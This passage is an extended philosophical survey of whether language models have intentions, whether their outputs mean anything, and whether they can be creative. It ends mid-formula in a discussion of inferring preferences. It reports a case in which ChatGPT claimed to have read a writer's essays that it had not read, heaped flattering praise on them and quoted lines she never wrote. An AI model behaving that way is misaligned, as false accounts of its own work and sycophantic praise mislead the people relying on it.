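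Cappelen and Dever conclude that people are speaking seriously when they say that a chatbot told them something. Their test is whether the speaker stands by the claim when challenged. A man who says that his refrigerator is angry with him will take it back if you ask whether refrigerators can be angry. But a woman who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and will probably add that the instructions were very detailed.

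Someone who says "ChatGPT told me" may well mean it literally. But a driver would also stand by "the satnav told me to turn left", and few drivers think that a satnav believes anything. There seems to be an undemanding sense of "tell" in which a device tells us something whenever it gives us information in words. ChatGPT plainly tells people things in that sense, but so does a satnav, so this kind of telling doesn't require intentions. In a more demanding sense, telling does require a speaker with intentions, but the sceptic disputes that ChatGPT tells anyone anything in that sense. The argument works only if there is a single sense of "tell" in which ChatGPT tells people things and telling requires intentions.

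Cappelen and Dever could answer that a chatbot does far more than a satnav, since it can defend its advice, admit a mistake or make a joke about the Underground. The reply is fair and makes the demanding sense more plausible for chatbots. It also changes the argument, which would now depend on the range and organisation of what models do rather than on a glance at one exchange.

### Representing the world and acting on it

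In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models fit existing theories of belief, desire and intention. Nearly all these theories require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein reach a different conclusion about each requirement.

Goldstein and Levinstein survey several conditions that philosophers have set for an internal state to represent something. The state should carry information about the thing, affect what the system does, and support sensible reasoning. Its structure should match the structure of what it represents, and some process of selection should have produced it, as evolution produced eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet all of these conditions, with training as the selection process.

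Their main example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second, much simpler program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because the probe might have computed the position itself from traces of the moves, the researchers also altered the internal activity to correspond to a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to match, which suggests that the model itself was using the information about the board.

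Later work, however, suggests that the Othello model may pick its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Models that can complete "A is B" also sometimes fail to complete "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein take such failures to show that the models' representations are complicated and depend heavily on context. They still conclude that the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong.

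However, a representation of the board is more like a belief than an intention, because it represents how things are. Someone who intends to take a corner also represents how things are *to be*, and that helps to bring it about. Dispositions to act therefore matter, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have them inconclusive.

Some of the evidence comes from bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, which leaves both with nothing if rejected. One version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after playing the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests some ability to reason strategically about other players, although the earlier game was also part of the text the model was continuing. Agents that write software provide better evidence. They can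 divide a large task into parts, and they often write out a plan and then follow it.

Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for caution about these agents, including that a user sets the overall goal and that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither is a strong reason to doubt that they have intentions in particular, since a builder intends to put up the wall that the client asked for, and a man with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea.

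A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goal, so one agent may intend to win at chess while another intends to write a poem. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that some of the model's statements are lies. The first reply suits intentions fairly well, since they can be brief. The second needs independent support, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody.

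### A rhyme word before the line

The philosopher Iwan Williams looked for intentions inside models more directly, in a paper called *Intention-like representations in language models?* Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out the five marks of an intention that he took from Michael Bratman and other philosophers of action:

- It has the function of making the world fit its content.
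- It can concern something well in the future.
- It can be abstract, so that many different outcomes would satisfy it, as when you intend to buy your sister a present but haven't decided what.
- It involves commitment. It is fairly stable, it has to be consistent with your other intentions, and it closes the question of what to do.
- It forms part of larger plans.

Williams examined two kinds of internal state. The first is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues discovered while studying how models pick up a task from examples (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023). If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and then gives a new word, a model will usually supply its opposite. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of the network's components carry a compact representation of the task. When they extracted this representation as a vector and inserted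 it while the model was processing unrelated text with no examples, the model would carry out the task. Adding two such vectors sometimes produced a vector for a more complex task.

The other kind of state comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, improvises the second line and looks for a rhyme only at the end, or has the rhyme ready before the line begins.

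To find out, the researchers built a simplified copy of the model. They replaced some of its parts with components trained to give the same outputs from the same inputs, but with far fewer active at once. Many of these components, called features, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or idea. The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others.

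In one test, the first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they introduced "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". The interventions changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, which is good evidence that the state representing the final word was helping to shape the line.

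The same research found that many of the features active for a concept are shared across English, French and Chinese text, and that separate mechanisms put the result into a particular language. A state that is shared across three languages and comes before the choice of words looks more like Sita's knowledge of the way to New York University than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allowed.

Williams concluded that both kinds of state can be abstract, can concern something at least ten tokens ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. He was more doubtful about commitment and planning. According to Friedman and Duede, a model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme often still writes a line that would also suit "cat", so the rejected word keeps some influence. Williams also found that these states constrain one another less strictly than a person's intentions do. According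 to AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, his view is that current models appear intention-like in some respects and fall short in others. He thinks that if the states are intentions at all, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Even if a model fully intended to end a line with "rabbit", that would not be a communicative intention, because nothing in the rhyme experiment concerns a reader. To mean something in Grice's sense, the model would also need some understanding of other minds.

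A more recent paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), examines whether models can control their internal states. Researchers told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while *not* thinking about it, and measured how strongly the network represented the word. Every model represented it more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most also represented it more than usual when told not to, as people do when told not to think of an elephant. In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation had faded by the last stage of processing and had no real effect on what the model wrote. This suggests that those models can hold something in mind, so to speak, without putting it into words. It is weaker evidence of intention than the rhyme experiment, because an intention is supposed to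 affect what one does.

*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses the word "intention" much more freely, to mean the model's internal state just before it produces its answer. The paper predicts that extra reasoning steps enrich this state, and that researchers will be able to recover facts from it that never appear in the answer. Such a result would show that a model has more information than it expresses. Showing that the state is an intention would also require showing that it has something like the features on Williams's list.

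### Whether the findings are too fragile

Friedman and Duede think that this kind of research studies models at the wrong level. They object that a state can resemble a belief or an intention in one experiment but turn out to be something else when circumstances change. In the Othello research, for instance, the results change greatly when the probe sorts the squares into "my turn" and "your turn" instead of "black" and "white". Another group used only affirmative sentences to train a probe to tell whether a model was treating a statement as true, and the probe failed on negative sentences. Later researchers have partly fixed this problem, but Friedman and Duede say there is still no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

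They also argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish states that respond differently to circumstances. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Either attitude would affect what she says in court, so we could tell them apart only by seeing what she says or does elsewhere, perhaps when a friend asks her in private or when she has to decide whether to lend the client money.

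They apply the same reasoning to the rhyme. Williams took the continuing influence of "cat" as a sign that the model was not committed to "hat". But people who are committed to a plan often keep a backup. A family that has decided on a picnic may choose the park beside the museum in case it rains, so the museum influences how they carry out their plan. The model might likewise have been committed to "hat" while keeping "cat" as a backup.

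This weakens Williams's evidence against commitment but isn't evidence for commitment, because a system that was merely weighing two likely endings would show the same pattern. It would help to interrupt the line with several words that lead away from the planned rhyme and see whether the model returns to it, as a poet set on the word would try to do. Researchers could repeat this with different kinds of poem and different instructions.

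Friedman and Duede want broadly this kind of research. They propose varying a model's prompts, tools, training and the amount of earlier conversation it can use, to see which patterns of behaviour persist. They compare this with work on weakly electric fish. Researchers had mapped one of the fish's responses by applying electrical signals across the whole body, but they had to watch the fish catch prey before they understood that hunting involved a different, more localised signal. They then found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

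The charge of fragility applies to some of the findings more than others. It is a serious problem for probes, which may pick up information that the model never uses. The rhyme experiment already connects the model's inner workings with its behaviour, since changing a feature changed the line. But it lacks variety, because writing a couplet is a narrow task that takes a few seconds. Friedman and Duede accept research on the inner workings of models but think behaviour should guide it. They also think scientists can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether they have mental states.

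### Intentions as a useful description

Pragmatists go further and hold that we can properly talk about a system's intentions without first finding them inside it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Large Language Models*, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict that she will wave to the driver, even though we know nothing about what her neurons are doing. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and pragmatists think its usefulness is enough to justify it.

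Chatbot users can work out what to type next by thinking about what the chatbot knows, what it has confused with something else, or what it expects from them. A description of its billions of numerical weights would not help them. By contrast, engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics than with theories about what the rover wants.

According to van Dijk and colleagues, people who deny that a model has "real" understanding are talking about something nobody can observe from outside, in machines or in other people. If a Chinese speaker took Searle's place in the room, the people passing in questions would notice no difference. Searle would reply that this is his point, since there would be a difference for the person in the room. The claim that mental states are hidden is also less convincing for language models than for people, because researchers can record and alter everything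 that happens inside a model, even if they do not yet understand most of it.

Some philosophers, whom Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationists, hold that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in a way that beliefs and desires best explain. If they are right, a model that behaves this way really has beliefs and desires. Van Dijk and colleagues, who take the pragmatist view, make the weaker claim that we can be justified in talking as if the model had them. They allow that scientists may have good reason to avoid such talk, for example because it fits poorly with what neuroscience has found about mental states in the brain.

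The usefulness of attributing intentions to a model also varies from case to case. If you assume that a chatbot wants to help you, you will correctly predict that it will try to answer your question, but not that it may recommend a book that doesn't exist. The more a model's behaviour changes with small changes in the wording of a prompt, the less useful it is to assume that the model has a lasting aim. So the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein is a problem for the pragmatist too.

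### Enough agency to create

If language models have goals of some kind, they may meet the intentional agency condition and count as creative even for people who think creativity requires an agent. Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, argued for a similar conclusion about systems that make art. She argued that some of them could meet every requirement of Berys Gaut's account of creativity except agency, then defended a minimal account of agency that an AI system could also meet.

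A minimal account of intention must still exclude Gaut's oyster. Requiring the system to represent its goal would do this, since nothing in the oyster represents a pearl. The same requirement would not obviously exclude Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented "rabbit" before it began the line and used that representation to reach the word. Software agents that test and revise their own work come closer still to what Gaut calls flair.

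A user asked for the poem, but creativity can hardly require an artist to decide unprompted to make art. Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel because a pope commissioned it, and nobody thinks less of his creativity for that. He still had to decide how to carry out the commission and whether the result was any good. Helliwell distinguishes several levels of autonomy, from a tool that helps with a small part of somebody's picture to a system that decides for itself to make art, which she thought in 2022 no existing system had done. Just below that highest level, she describes systems that do most of the work and set some of their own smaller goals, and a commissioned artist works in much the same way.

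The intentional agency condition also requires that the agent *want* its goal, which is harder to establish. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever list eight typical features of desire and count a system as having desires if it has enough of them. Someone who wants something typically acts to bring it about, pays attention to information that bears on it, and takes pleasure in seeming to get it. A model could plausibly do the first two without the third, and on this account that might be enough. Brainard would reject this standard, because a system to which nothing mattered could still meet it.

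## The view that outputs can be meaningful or creative without an intending mind

Nobody has settled whether a language model intends or wants anything, but some philosophers think we can judge its output without knowing. In their view, a sentence can be true and a design can be creative even if the system that produced it intended nothing.

### A true sentence that nobody meant

Suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that this is a true English sentence with its ordinary meaning. They leave aside whether Claude means this. Their claim is about sentence meaning, which they think can exist without speaker meaning.

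The debate can be described as a puzzle about three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbot text is meaningful, that text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful, and Cappelen and Dever deny that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful text needs an intention behind it.

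A sign at a railway station that announces a late train gets its meaning from the engineers who built it to report delays, and a bank's form letter works the same way. But no engineer decided what Claude should say about Spain or chose its words. If Claude's output has a meaning, it must come from something other than its designers' intentions.

### What was wrong with ChatGPT's answers

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would." She sent a link to an essay, and it called the piece "stunning". Later she noticed that it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether it was actually reading her work. It replied that it was reading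 every word, and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it said that it had been unable to open an essay on one website but could usually read posts on another. Stone and Stojnić say it had not read those posts either.

Critics of these answers will probably say that ChatGPT's account of its reading was false, that its praise was flattery and that it invented the quotations. Stone and Stojnić point out that all these complaints assume the text meant something, since a meaningless string of letters cannot be false. AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy and trace it partly to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer answers that support their mistakes to answers that correct them. But we can tell whether an answer agrees with someone only if we know what it means. The line about Instagram counts as an invented quotation only because the reply presented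 it as coming from Guinzburg's essay. Similarly, when ChatGPT offered to help, the offer was misleading only if "those pieces" referred to her essays.

A sceptic can restate the complaints more cautiously by saying that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to interpret as a false claim about reading. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome. They also worry that anyone who used it consistently would end up saying that human speech, too, has only the meaning its audience gives it.

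A cumbersome description can still be correct, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's is fairly short. On their account, Guinzburg was in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written the replies, and the replies were false within that pretence. Similarly, people criticise a film character for lying without thinking the actor has lied. So the exchange shows that we usually treat chatbot text as meaningful when we criticise it, but not that the text is meaningful. To show that, Stone and Stojnić need their argument about human speech.

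### When people say what they did not mean

Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6pm. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped at 4pm, an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives Jane the medication at 7pm. The doctor had something else in mind, but the nurse can fairly say she followed his instructions. In another example, the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

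Slips of the tongue are better evidence, because the speaker does not even intend the word that comes out. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, because "rats" still means rats even though she was thinking of cats.

Psychologists' models of speech explain how this happens. A speaker starts with a concept, such as that of a dog, which activates the entry for "dog" in her mental lexicon, the store of words she knows. The activation spreads to related entries, such as "cat" and "bone", and the most active entry is selected. Usually that is the right one, but sometimes a related word is selected and she says "cat", or asks for a tennis bat instead of a racket. Other slips occur when she assembles the sounds, as when "big feet" comes out as "fig beet". All this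 happens automatically and outside her awareness, so her intention cannot guarantee which word she says.

Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word someone has produced depends on which entry the process selected from the lexicon, and that the word's meaning depends on the history of that entry. The "racket" used in tennis goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that annoys the neighbours began in Middle English as an imitation of a noise. Each speaker picks up both words from people who already use them. Waves that happen to carve "Spain" in the sand have not produced a word, because they have not selected one from any lexicon, and the same is true of Putnam's ant.

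A language model, by contrast, gets its words from people. Early in training, its internal vectors for "racket" differ only randomly from one passage to the next. The training algorithm then pushes them apart, because the model predicts better if it treats "racket" near "serve" differently from "racket" near "din". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that trained models distinguish and select fine-grained word senses in this way. They don't think the model must also follow English conventions on purpose. A chess program doesn't intend to obey the rules of chess, but we still count its outputs as moves.

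Their account has the same result as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's in the case of Sita and the bat in the window. Sita both intended to talk about an animal and selected the word for the animal, so we cannot tell from her case which of these fixed the meaning. In the quiz, the contestant's intention does not match the selected word, and we judge the answer by the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant still meant to speak English and to answer the question. Perhaps a speaker needs some such general intention before any of her words count as English. Slips can't rule this out, because people who make them are already trying to say something. Someone who mumbles "the train is late" in her sleep is a fairer comparison with a chatbot. She probably isn't trying to tell anyone anything, but most people would agree that she has spoken English and would know what the words mean.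 The history of the words seems to be enough to give them that meaning.

### Pronouns

Pronouns are harder, because you can't find out which woman "she" refers to by looking the word up, as the example of Sita, Maya and the red glasses showed. Stone and Stojnić think the conventions of language do far more to settle what a pronoun refers to than most philosophers suppose. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find this odd and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If listeners just chose the most sensible interpretation, they would take "her" to be Thatcher.

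Stone and Stojnić infer a rule that when two clauses describe parallel events, an unstressed object pronoun in the second refers to the object of the first. The rule applies even when the result is nonsense or the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher.

Other sentences allow more than one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Phil because of what he did, or joined in by poking Stanley. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence has two possible structures, and each determines who "him" is.

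This leaves part of the difficulty in place, because something must still determine which structure a particular output has. For a person, it could be the structure her language system built as she spoke, whatever she intended. A chatbot would need an internal state that does the same job, and we would have to look inside the model to find out whether it has one. If it has none and the surrounding text does not settle the structure, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that there is no fact about who was wearing the glasses.

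### What the surrounding text can replace

People use much more than the conventions of a language to interpret a remark. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and a listener might need to know what the speaker thinks of the person who wrote it to tell which. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses "context" for everything that bears on meaning, including the situation, people's purposes and the world they share. He calls the part of context that is surrounding text "co-text".

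Durt argues that co-text is all a language model has. He rejects an argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who points out that you can learn part of the meaning of "shehnai" without seeing or hearing one, if someone tells you it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that grasping connections between words is a way of grasping meaning, so models learn meanings too. Durt replies that the explanation helps you only because you already understand some of the words in it. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because the animal is already part of her world, and because she has learned something about communicating before she has any words.

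But chatbots often respond as if they understood the situation. Durt attributes this to the training text, which people wrote in particular situations and for their own purposes. Its patterns therefore reflect how people use language to deal with the world. People write differently about a bat at a cricket match and a bat in a cave, and a model that has learned the difference can give a suitable answer without having been to either place. Durt therefore thinks it is too simple to call models parrots. They recombine the patterns in new ways that people find meaningful, and readers supply the rest of the context.

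Durt's explanation of the models' success is more convincing than his claim about their limits. He says adding a camera to a model would only give it more co-text, because the camera's signals would be further data to relate to other data. But a brain also receives only signals from the eyes and ears. The form of the input therefore can't be what separates the child from the model, and Durt has to rely on the life the child shares with other people. He thinks the output's meaning depends on people who can place the text in a context, while Stone and Stojnić think conventions already give the text a meaning. On either view, the text can be meaningful even if the model understands nothing.

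### Creativity without an intending creator

Writers on AI and creativity fall into two broad camps. Denialists think nothing AI produces is creative, however good it looks, because the process behind it lacks something essential, such as agency or curiosity. Stokes and Paul hold this view, as does Brainard. Accommodationists think AI can be creative and that our account of creativity should allow for this.

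In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) take the accommodationist side but accept one of the denialists' main premises, that AI has no intentional agency. They take such agency to involve *consciously* pursuing goals. They also say that AI cannot represent an output before producing it, which fits poorly with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before it began its line. Their argument doesn't need that claim, however, because they propose dropping intentional agency as a general requirement for creativity.

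Denialists often defend the condition on the grounds that it sounds unnatural to call spilled paint or a sunset creative. Pearson and colleagues reply that usage is changing. They tracked the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" in Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022, and found that "AI creates" rose sharply from about 2017. They also found a clear rise in online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022.

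Pearson and colleagues admit that some of these writers may be speaking metaphorically or without much thought, and that others may be wrongly attributing intentions to AI. Some may be denying that AI creates anything, although Pearson and colleagues doubt that denials could explain such a large rise. They also accept that a common way of talking may be incorrect.

A more basic limitation is that their searches for "AI creates" might also pick up sentences about new jobs or new dangers, which have nothing to do with creativity. The phrase would also become more common anyway as people wrote more about AI. It would be better to collect passages about whether a particular AI picture or poem is creative, and see whether the writer says yes in a growing share of them. The searches also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss most of the period in which the public has used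 such systems.

Pearson and colleagues also argue from the purpose of the word "creative". They suggest that it helps us identify sources of new and valuable things and encourage them with attention and money. Excluding accidents serves this purpose, because a grant to someone who made a good picture by knocking over a pot of paint is unlikely to produce another. But AI systems repeatedly produce new and valuable things, and money spent on them can lead to more. Pearson and colleagues therefore propose to replace the intentional agency condition with a requirement of consistency, so that something is creative if it is new, valuable and the product of a system that can consistently produce such things. Consistency requires grounds for expecting more work of similar quality, as well as past successes.

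Pearson and colleagues add that the intentional agency condition encourages bias. In several experiments, people valued a work less, and were less likely to call it creative, when they believed that AI had made it. Pearson and colleagues treat judgements made without knowing the maker as the unbiased standard, but this assumes that the maker is irrelevant to creativity, which denialists dispute. A reader who learns that a machine wrote a moving poem about grief may have a reason to stop calling it creative. She is plainly biased only if she also thinks less of qualities that don't depend on the maker, such as the poem's rhymes.

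### Tuned like a guitar

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan suggests how AI's successes could be neither intended nor accidental. He compares a neural network to a guitar tuned to an open chord, whose notes harmonise when strummed because someone tuned it that way. He thinks training tunes a network in a similar way, by adjusting millions of weights. He says much the same about the songwriter Neil Young, who reports that he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and begins again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". On this account, Young's experiences and genes have tuned him to be the songwriter he is, and his songs can come from that tuning without being intended or accidental.

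Langland-Hassan also considers the suspicion that any creativity in a program belongs to the programmer. If a program follows rules that somebody wrote for it, that person has already done the inventive part. But a neural network learns from examples instead of being given such rules.

Like Brainard's houseplants, the guitar shows that something can be neither intended nor accidental. But it does not show that tuning is enough for creativity, because a guitar is not creative and produces the same chord every time you strum it. Young's case is also less clear than it looks. He does not deliberately produce each idea, but he sits down to write a song and decides when to stop, which is compatible with a general intention like the one that guided the carpenter without a guidebook.

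The idea of tuning works better as part of an account of an ability. A woman who can speak Spanish has that ability even when she is silent, because of how her brain is organised. A system's ability to create might likewise depend on its functional organisation (what its parts do and how they work together, whatever they are made of). Nothing in a guitar can come up with a new tune or drop a bad one, but a language model can write different poems for different requests, and an agent that tests its own work can discard what fails. This seems the best way to understand the consistency that Pearson and colleagues ask for, because it gives us a reason beyond the system's record to expect more good work.

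It also helps them answer Paul and Stokes's argument from praise. Pearson and colleagues think the word "creative" expresses approval, and that this approval amounts to praise only when we call people creative. We can approve of evolution's solution to a problem, and want to learn how it came about, without thinking evolution deserves credit.

### Whether usage settles anything

A growing habit of calling AI creative may show only how people talk, not whether AI is creative. Similarly, however often people say that the sun rises, this doesn't show that the sun goes round the earth.

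Pearson and colleagues can reply that creativity is unlike the movement of the sun. They call it a social concept, and think an account of such a concept should roughly fit how people use the word. Similarly, what counts as money depends partly on what people accept as money. They can also point out that denialists themselves appealed to what sounds natural. If more people now find it natural to call AI creative, the denialists lose some of their evidence, though they could still be right.

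That is a good reply if usage has changed, but counts of "AI creates" are weak evidence that it has. So Pearson and colleagues must rely mainly on their argument about what the word is for. People may also want the word for other purposes, such as recognising what someone has put into her work.

The objection is weaker against Stone and Stojnić. They begin with how users talk about chatbots, but they argue mainly from slips of the tongue and pronouns. Usage is also relevant to their subject in a way that it isn't to astronomy, since "Madrid" names a city only because people use it that way.

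### Whether the words still mean enough

A denialist might instead accept these conclusions and say they are compatible with her view. Brainard argues that AI lacks the sort of creativity "we prize in humans". If "creative" now means only that a system consistently produces new and valuable things, the denialist can agree that AI is creative and say she meant something else. "Meaningful" may now seem to require just as little. Stone and Stojnić call meaning a low bar, and they accept that a program could clear it by mindlessly stitching together passages from other people's texts.

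A low bar for meaning is useful because it lets us say that what Guinzburg read was false without first deciding whether ChatGPT has a mind. It also lets us criticize a chatbot's output on other grounds. Stone and Stojnić imagine a later chatbot that can read as an editor does and actually finds her essays stunning. They think it should still not gush over them, because extravagant praise leads people to overestimate a product and use it compulsively.

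Pearson and colleagues can say that the thin sense of "creative" is enough for some purposes. If a language model discovered a cure for cancer, it would hardly matter whether the model had expressed anything of its own. They also keep the intentional agency condition for cases where the producer matters. A love letter is valuable because the writer means it, so one from ChatGPT is as unacceptable as one from a ghostwriter. They say the same about eulogies and paintings such as van Gogh's, which we value partly because they convey his struggle with life. Courts also need the condition to decide who is responsible for an ingenious fraud.

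This is a good answer to the charge that nothing is at stake, but anyone who gives it concedes a lot to the denialist. If a love letter needs a writer with feelings, then a system without feelings cannot produce some of what people value most in creative work, whatever we call it. The two camps would then disagree mainly about how many other things are like love letters. Many readers would say novels are, though bridge designs probably aren't.

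Langland-Hassan is optimistic about AI in general, but he makes a similar concession. He suspects that AI may lack an individual perspective because developers train general-purpose models on almost everything they can find and give no special weight to any of it. He wonders whether models trained on small, carefully chosen collections will give a stronger impression of such a perspective. That impression could be enough for someone who judges only the novel, but a reader who wants to know how life seemed to its author would need a person to have written it.

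## Whether a system can learn what people mean from what they do

Premise (3) is that a system with only records of what people do cannot grasp what they mean. Someone who defends it can accept that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, because her claim is about speaker meaning. She thinks the same behaviour always fits several explanations, as the film of the eyelid did, and that recording more behaviour would not show which explanation is right.

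### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the worry vivid with a sum, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have done plenty of addition but never with a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should answer 5 if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have. He suggests that you have meant *quus* by it all along:

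x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits this rule as well as it fits addition. If you say you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the total, the sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant something that agrees with counting only for heaps smaller than 57.

The fact that you would have answered 125 if asked last year doesn't establish that you meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. A boy who always forgets to carry would answer 115, and we still think he means addition and gets it wrong. We can't use the answers he would give as evidence of what he means unless we already know which of them are mistakes.

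Kripke's sceptic went further and denied that any fact, even one in your own mind, determines which rule you meant. The defender needs only the weaker claim that past use fits both rules. But children learn to add from a finite number of sums that also fit both rules, so something besides the examples must rule out quus. A bias toward simple rules would be enough, since quus has an arbitrary exception at 57, and a machine can have that bias too.

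### Someone who always picks tea

Simplicity is much less help in working out what people want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her good sense and all her biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she does in every situation:

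p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out p and R. Suppose that Ann always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts of her fit:

- She is a rational tea-lover, who prefers tea and picks what she prefers.
- She is a perfectly self-defeating coffee-lover, who prefers coffee and always picks what she likes least.
- She is a creature of habit, who would pick tea whatever she preferred.

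Armstrong and Mindermann show that accounts of these three kinds exist for any policy. Watching Ann for longer won't show which is correct, because the proof assumes the observer already knows everything she would do.

They then ask whether a preference for simple explanations would help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since running the planner on the reward function gives you the policy, no account of Ann can be much simpler than her policy. All three accounts come close to that limit. For the creature of habit, for example, the program needs little more than the policy and an instruction to follow it. A realistic account of Ann's tastes and biases also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple. You get it by reversing every value in the reward function and having the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward function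 it is given.

The true account is probably longer than all three. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to separate how much each buyer valued the chocolate from how much the digits influenced the price they would pay. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their case is an argument, not a proof. Their formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

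Working out what people mean is similar to working out what they prefer. A listener has to separate what a speaker wanted to say from how well he said it. If he says "See you on Tuesday", he may mean Tuesday, or he may mean Thursday and have mixed up the days. A speaker who always meant the opposite of what he said, because he reliably chose the wrong words, would sound exactly like one who meant what he said.

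So there is good support for premise (2), that what people do does not determine what they mean. Premise (3) also requires that the learner has nothing to go on except behaviour and a preference for simplicity. But people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The hope is that a few of them, with enough data, would settle the rest.

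The proof also leaves out one advantage of the ordinary explanation, which is that it helps predict new choices. An observer who knows Ann's whole policy has nothing left to predict, but a real learner has seen only some of her choices. When a café offers her hot chocolate for the first time, the habit account can't help the learner predict her choice, because it just lists what she does. An account of her tastes can help. A system that has to predict new cases therefore has a reason to represent what people want. That reason doesn't rule out the self-defeating coffee-lover, whose behaviour matches the tea-lover's in every case. To rule her out, the learner must assume that people mostly choose what they want.

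### How an assumption about speakers recovers a meaning

Linguists have worked out in detail how much can be inferred from an assumption of this sort. Suppose someone tells you that Alex ate some of the cookies. Her sentence is true even if he ate them all, but you will probably conclude that he left a few. Degen (2023) sets out Grice's traditional explanation in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*. The speaker could have said "all", which would have been more informative, and she would have said it if she knew it was true. She knows how many he ate, so he didn't eat them all.

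In that form the inference either succeeds or fails. The rational speech act model uses probabilities instead, in three steps. For example, suppose two possible worlds are equally likely. In one, Alex ate some but not all of the cookies, and in the other he ate all of them. The speaker can say only "some" or "all".

The calculation begins with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out the worlds in which the words are false. When she hears "all", she is certain that he ate them all. "Some" is true in both worlds, so she gives each a probability of 0.5.

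Next comes a speaker who wants this listener to arrive at the truth:

P(words | world) ∝ P_literal(world | words)^α

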